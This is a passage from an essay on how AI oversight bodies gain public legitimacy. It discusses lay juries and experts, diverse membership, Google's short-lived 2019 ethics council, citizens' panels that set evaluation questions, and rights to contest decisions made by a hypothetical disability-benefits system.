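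Experts had less legitimacy among Republicans than among Democrats, although Republicans still preferred them to a basic lay jury. Lay juries gained legitimacy across the political spectrum when they were larger and their members knew about the news and discussed the content. Where one party distrusts experts, an overseer might therefore lose less support by adding such a jury than by adding more experts.

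A larger jury probably seems less elitist because people can see, without calculating, that it is more likely to include members of small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random jury of five has a 59% chance of including none of its members. The chance is 28% for a jury of twelve and 4% for a jury of thirty. Selecting jurors for knowledge makes a jury somewhat less representative of the country, because a test of news knowledge, for example, is likely to disproportionately exclude people with little education. Training jurors after they join would avoid this but require several paid days.

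Another experiment seems to show the opposite. It described a government that uses AI in decisions about social welfare, and asked 978 people on a Chinese survey platform who should answer for those decisions and who should hold that party to account. Participants saw every combination of three parties that could answer for the decisions (the AI system, its developers and the officials who operate it) and three possible overseers (political leaders, experts and citizens). They considered citizens the most legitimate overseers. The researchers had predicted that experts would rank first, on the theory that people want problems solved without having to take part in politics, and that few citizens could follow the technology. Participants also thought that officials should answer for a decision, ahead of the developers, with the AI system last.

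The two results may differ because the experiments asked about different tasks. Martel and colleagues asked who should decide whether content is misleading, which is a question of fact. The Chinese participants judged who may demand an explanation from a government and pass judgment on its conduct. Similarly, a patient may want a surgeon to operate and still think that patients, not surgeons, should be able to question the hospital. The experiments also differ in country, subject and how they described the citizens, so we can't be sure that the task explains the gap. An experiment that asked the same people about both tasks would show whether it does.

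### People like me

A body can seem more legitimate because of who its members are. In *All Male Panels?*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2019) told Americans about a legislative committee that was either all male or half female, and varied the issue and the decision. Participants trusted the process more when women held half the seats, whatever the committee decided. Women's presence also made the decision itself seem more legitimate when it went against women's interests, and there were signs that this effect was stronger among men.

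If a balanced committee makes a harmful decision easier to accept, as that last finding suggests, a developer could recruit a varied board for that purpose. Putting two claimants on the disability panel might reassure the public about a system that still gets 15% of certain claims wrong. Representation improves oversight only if the new members can change what the body does. This experiment measured beliefs about a fictional committee, not the quality of its work.

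Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, found that outsiders were more inclined to think a citizens' panel legitimate if they saw its members as "like me". The effect may also run the other way, since people who already approve of such panels may identify more readily with their members. The finding also suggests that learning could make members seem less like the public. After three weekends with experts, a bus driver on an AI panel would know far more about AI than her neighbours, and if she changed her mind, they might conclude that the experts had unduly influenced her. Members, including dissenters, could help by describing in their own words what changed their minds.

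Citizens also have to know that a panel exists before its membership can reassure them, and most will never hear of it. A national broadcaster that followed six members through the process might do more for perceived legitimacy than a perfect sampling method, though sampling would still affect the quality of the result.

### Nine days at Google

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The eight members included academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter that called for James's removal and described her as hostile to transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, gave up his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

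Google lost people's confidence by choosing members from beyond one narrow circle. Some conservatives would have seen James's seat as a sign that a company they thought left-wing was willing to listen, but many employees took it to mean that Google considered their colleagues' rights open to debate. By then, Google could not have satisfied both groups, whether it kept her or removed her.

Political balance raised the legitimacy of lay juries in the survey by Martel and colleagues, so breadth alone doesn't explain the failure of Google's council. The survey's jurors were hypothetical and unnamed, whereas James had a long public record. Google had also picked all eight members itself without public nominations, and the council could only advise. People had little to judge it by except its members. If Google had first published the council's purpose, powers and selection process, the dispute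 might have been about a selection rule, which is easier to defend than a list of friends and opponents. It might also have been just as bitter, because the employees objected to what James stood for.

Giving a seat to people whom a system affects is different from giving one to a viewpoint. The disability panel needs claimants because they know things about the system that others don't. It doesn't need someone who thinks disability benefits should not exist, even if many voters share that view, because its job is to check whether the system decides claims correctly.

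### Opening the membership

Open nominations, which the UN used for its scientific panel, cost little to run and address the suspicion that a minister or company picked its friends. But an open call does not change who chooses. If the selectors come from the same circle as before, they may read 500 applications and still appoint people whose work they already know. They would do better to publish the skills and experience that the body lacks, and afterwards report how many applicants had them. The disability panel, for example, could advertise one place for a welfare lawyer and two for people who have claimed the benefit.

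Benefits claimants who join a panel should be paid. A professor can usually attend during paid working hours, while someone on benefits may lose money by attending. Cohen and Suzor argue that organisations that want wider participation will have to cover people's direct costs and invest in their ability to take part, since civil society groups often lack the necessary technical knowledge and money. Wielinga and Buijsman also discuss concerns about "epistemic exploitation", in which people who suffer from a problem do unpaid work educating others about it. Payment reduces the unfairness, but claimants may still tire of explaining their illnesses to strangers.

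Two members out of nine will lose any vote in which the other seven oppose them. A small group would be better served by the right to add a question. If either claimant could have required one extra test in each evaluation, the panel would have had to check fluctuating conditions even if the other seven thought it a waste of time. The experts would still decide how to run the test and what the results showed. The two members could also publish a short dissent, so that outsiders would know when the experts had overruled them.

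The paid seats need the same fixed terms and protection from dismissal as the others.

### Citizens set the questions, experts run the tests

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. Rose works at IBM and, while at Meta, helped run public consultations with Stanford University. He argues that his proposal frees experts to solve technical problems without constant political battles. This arrangement also fits the experiments fairly well, since people seem to want experts to judge facts and citizens to hold the powerful to account.

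The work could go back and forth in stages:

1. An independent organiser draws 60 people by lot. They hear from claimants, officials and experts who disagree with one another, and can call witnesses of their own.
2. The 60 agree on what worries them most, for example that the system treats some illnesses worse than others.
3. Evaluators turn each worry into a test. Here they might compare error rates across twelve types of illness.
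4. The evaluators show the tests to the citizens before running them, because this is where a question can quietly change its meaning. "Does it treat people fairly?" could become "Is the average error below 5%?"
5. The evaluators run the tests and publish the results, and the government answers each recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

Consultations that companies control often lack the last stage. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor doubt that these consultations disperse much power, because the company still chooses the questions and judges which recommendations are feasible. Rose lists public panels on AI in Snohomish and Utah but does not say how officials responded to them.

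The European Commission gave a fuller response to a citizens' panel on a neighbouring technology. In early 2023 it brought together about 140 randomly selected citizens to discuss virtual worlds, the shared digital environments that companies then called the metaverse. They made 23 recommendations, and the Commission drew on them in the strategy it published that July. Anyone can compare the two documents, which is an advantage over a consultation that ends with only an acknowledgement. But the comparison is weak evidence of influence, since the Commission may already have favoured the recommendations it adopted. A policy that officials had opposed beforehand and adopted because of the panel would be a clearer sign.

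Rose makes a much larger claim for public participation. He cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, for the finding that new ways of involving citizens helped raise trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also elected a different party in 2016 and did well in the first year of the pandemic, either of which could have raised trust greatly. Citizens' panels may have contributed, but nobody should expect one to raise trust in an AI regulator that much.

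### Plain reasons and a right to contest

The disability panel could publish two pages alongside its 240-page report, saying what it tested, what it found, which claimants the system serves worst, and what it did not check. Each claimant should also receive a plain-language letter explaining her own case, as Abiri recommends. The letter will be more useful if she can act on the reasons it gives. These steps may have a limited effect, because in Lee and colleagues' experiment, understanding an algorithm did not make people think it was fair.

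Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge decisions about AI as well as help make them. Consultations aim for agreement, and a group that is left out or outvoted needs another way to object. They compare this with courts and ombudsmen, who let citizens dispute a government's decision between elections. The possibility of a challenge also gives the people in charge a reason to stay responsive after the consultation ends. Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions, each of which would have mattered for the benefits system.

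People must be able to organise, because a pattern of errors is visible only across many decisions. A claimant who receives a wrong decision sees only her own letter and may assume she was unlucky. An association that collected a random 200 decisions about people with fluctuating conditions would expect to find about 30 errors, compared with three or four in 200 decisions about everyone else. The association therefore needs the right to bring a complaint about the system as a whole.

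The nine members who approved the system should not judge whether their approval was a mistake. A different body should hear the complaint and be able to order new tests. Abiri would also have the review follow a published timeline and correct the rule as well as the individual result. If it corrected only individual results, the association might win 30 appeals while the system kept making the same mistake.

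Finally, people need information from someone other than the body they are challenging. The association cannot draw a random sample of decisions if the ministry holds them all and releases none. Members' letters would mostly come from people with grievances, and the panel could rightly say they prove little about the error rate. Access to anonymised records would let the association, a newspaper or a university check the claim properly.

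Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of contestability depends on the system. A challenge to a benefits system can take three months without much danger if claimants receive money in the meantime. An evaluator who finds that a model can help build a weapon should not have to wait for a public hearing before warning anyone, and could not reveal all the evidence at a hearing anyway. But a reviewer with security clearance could examine the decision afterwards.

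### Tokens, amateurs and lobbies

Many campaigners expect participation to be a sham. Cohen and Suzor quote Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that powerful institutions can use participation to claim "that all sides were considered" while nothing changes. An overseer can reduce this risk by stating, before it invites anyone, which decisions are still open, who will respond and by when, and what happens if the response is late. If no decisions are open, it should publish its reasons instead of inviting people to take part. Even with these commitments, some activists will refuse to join, and they may be right that a protest would achieve more.

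The opposite objection is that amateurs will make oversight worse. This is a good reason not to let citizens grade a test of a model's chemistry knowledge. It is a weaker reason to keep them from choosing what to test, because experts have no special authority on whether wrongly refusing a benefit is worse than delaying one. Citizens may still choose badly, for example by spending the whole budget on a fear from last week's news and leaving nothing for a danger that few people have heard of. The overseer could reserve perhaps two-thirds of its tests for risks that experts identify and let the citizens' panel allocate the rest, so that each group could pursue what the other had missed.

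Organised groups are the most serious threat, since developers can use any process that is open to claimants. An open call lets a company encourage friendly academics to apply. A right to contest lets it challenge each failing result with better lawyers than anyone else has. A charity can also take over if the loudest one gets the claimants' seats and represents only the members who fund it. Selection by lot protects against some of this because nobody can campaign for a place, but it doesn't make a panel typical. If three people in a hundred accept the invitation, the panel can match the country in age, sex and region and still consist of people with free weekends and an unusual interest in public affairs.

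Whoever briefs a citizens' panel also influences it. Sixty citizens who hear only from evaluators in one network will probably come to share that network's outlook, and their agreement will look like independent support for it. Letting members call witnesses helps only if they know whom to ask for. The organiser could publish the list of speakers a month in advance and let critics nominate two more. At the end, members could say whether any point of view was missing.

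The right to contest an evaluator's verdict could have different rules for different parties. A developer already has engineers, lawyers and the evaluator's full report, so it could be limited to a single review of factual errors. Claimants and other outsiders could bring broader complaints if enough of them signed, with a small fund to pay for a lawyer or statistician. Developers would call this unequal treatment, and the objection would be fair if a complaint could ruin a product without evidence. The reviewing body should therefore order a new test before it overturns any verdict, regardless of who complained.
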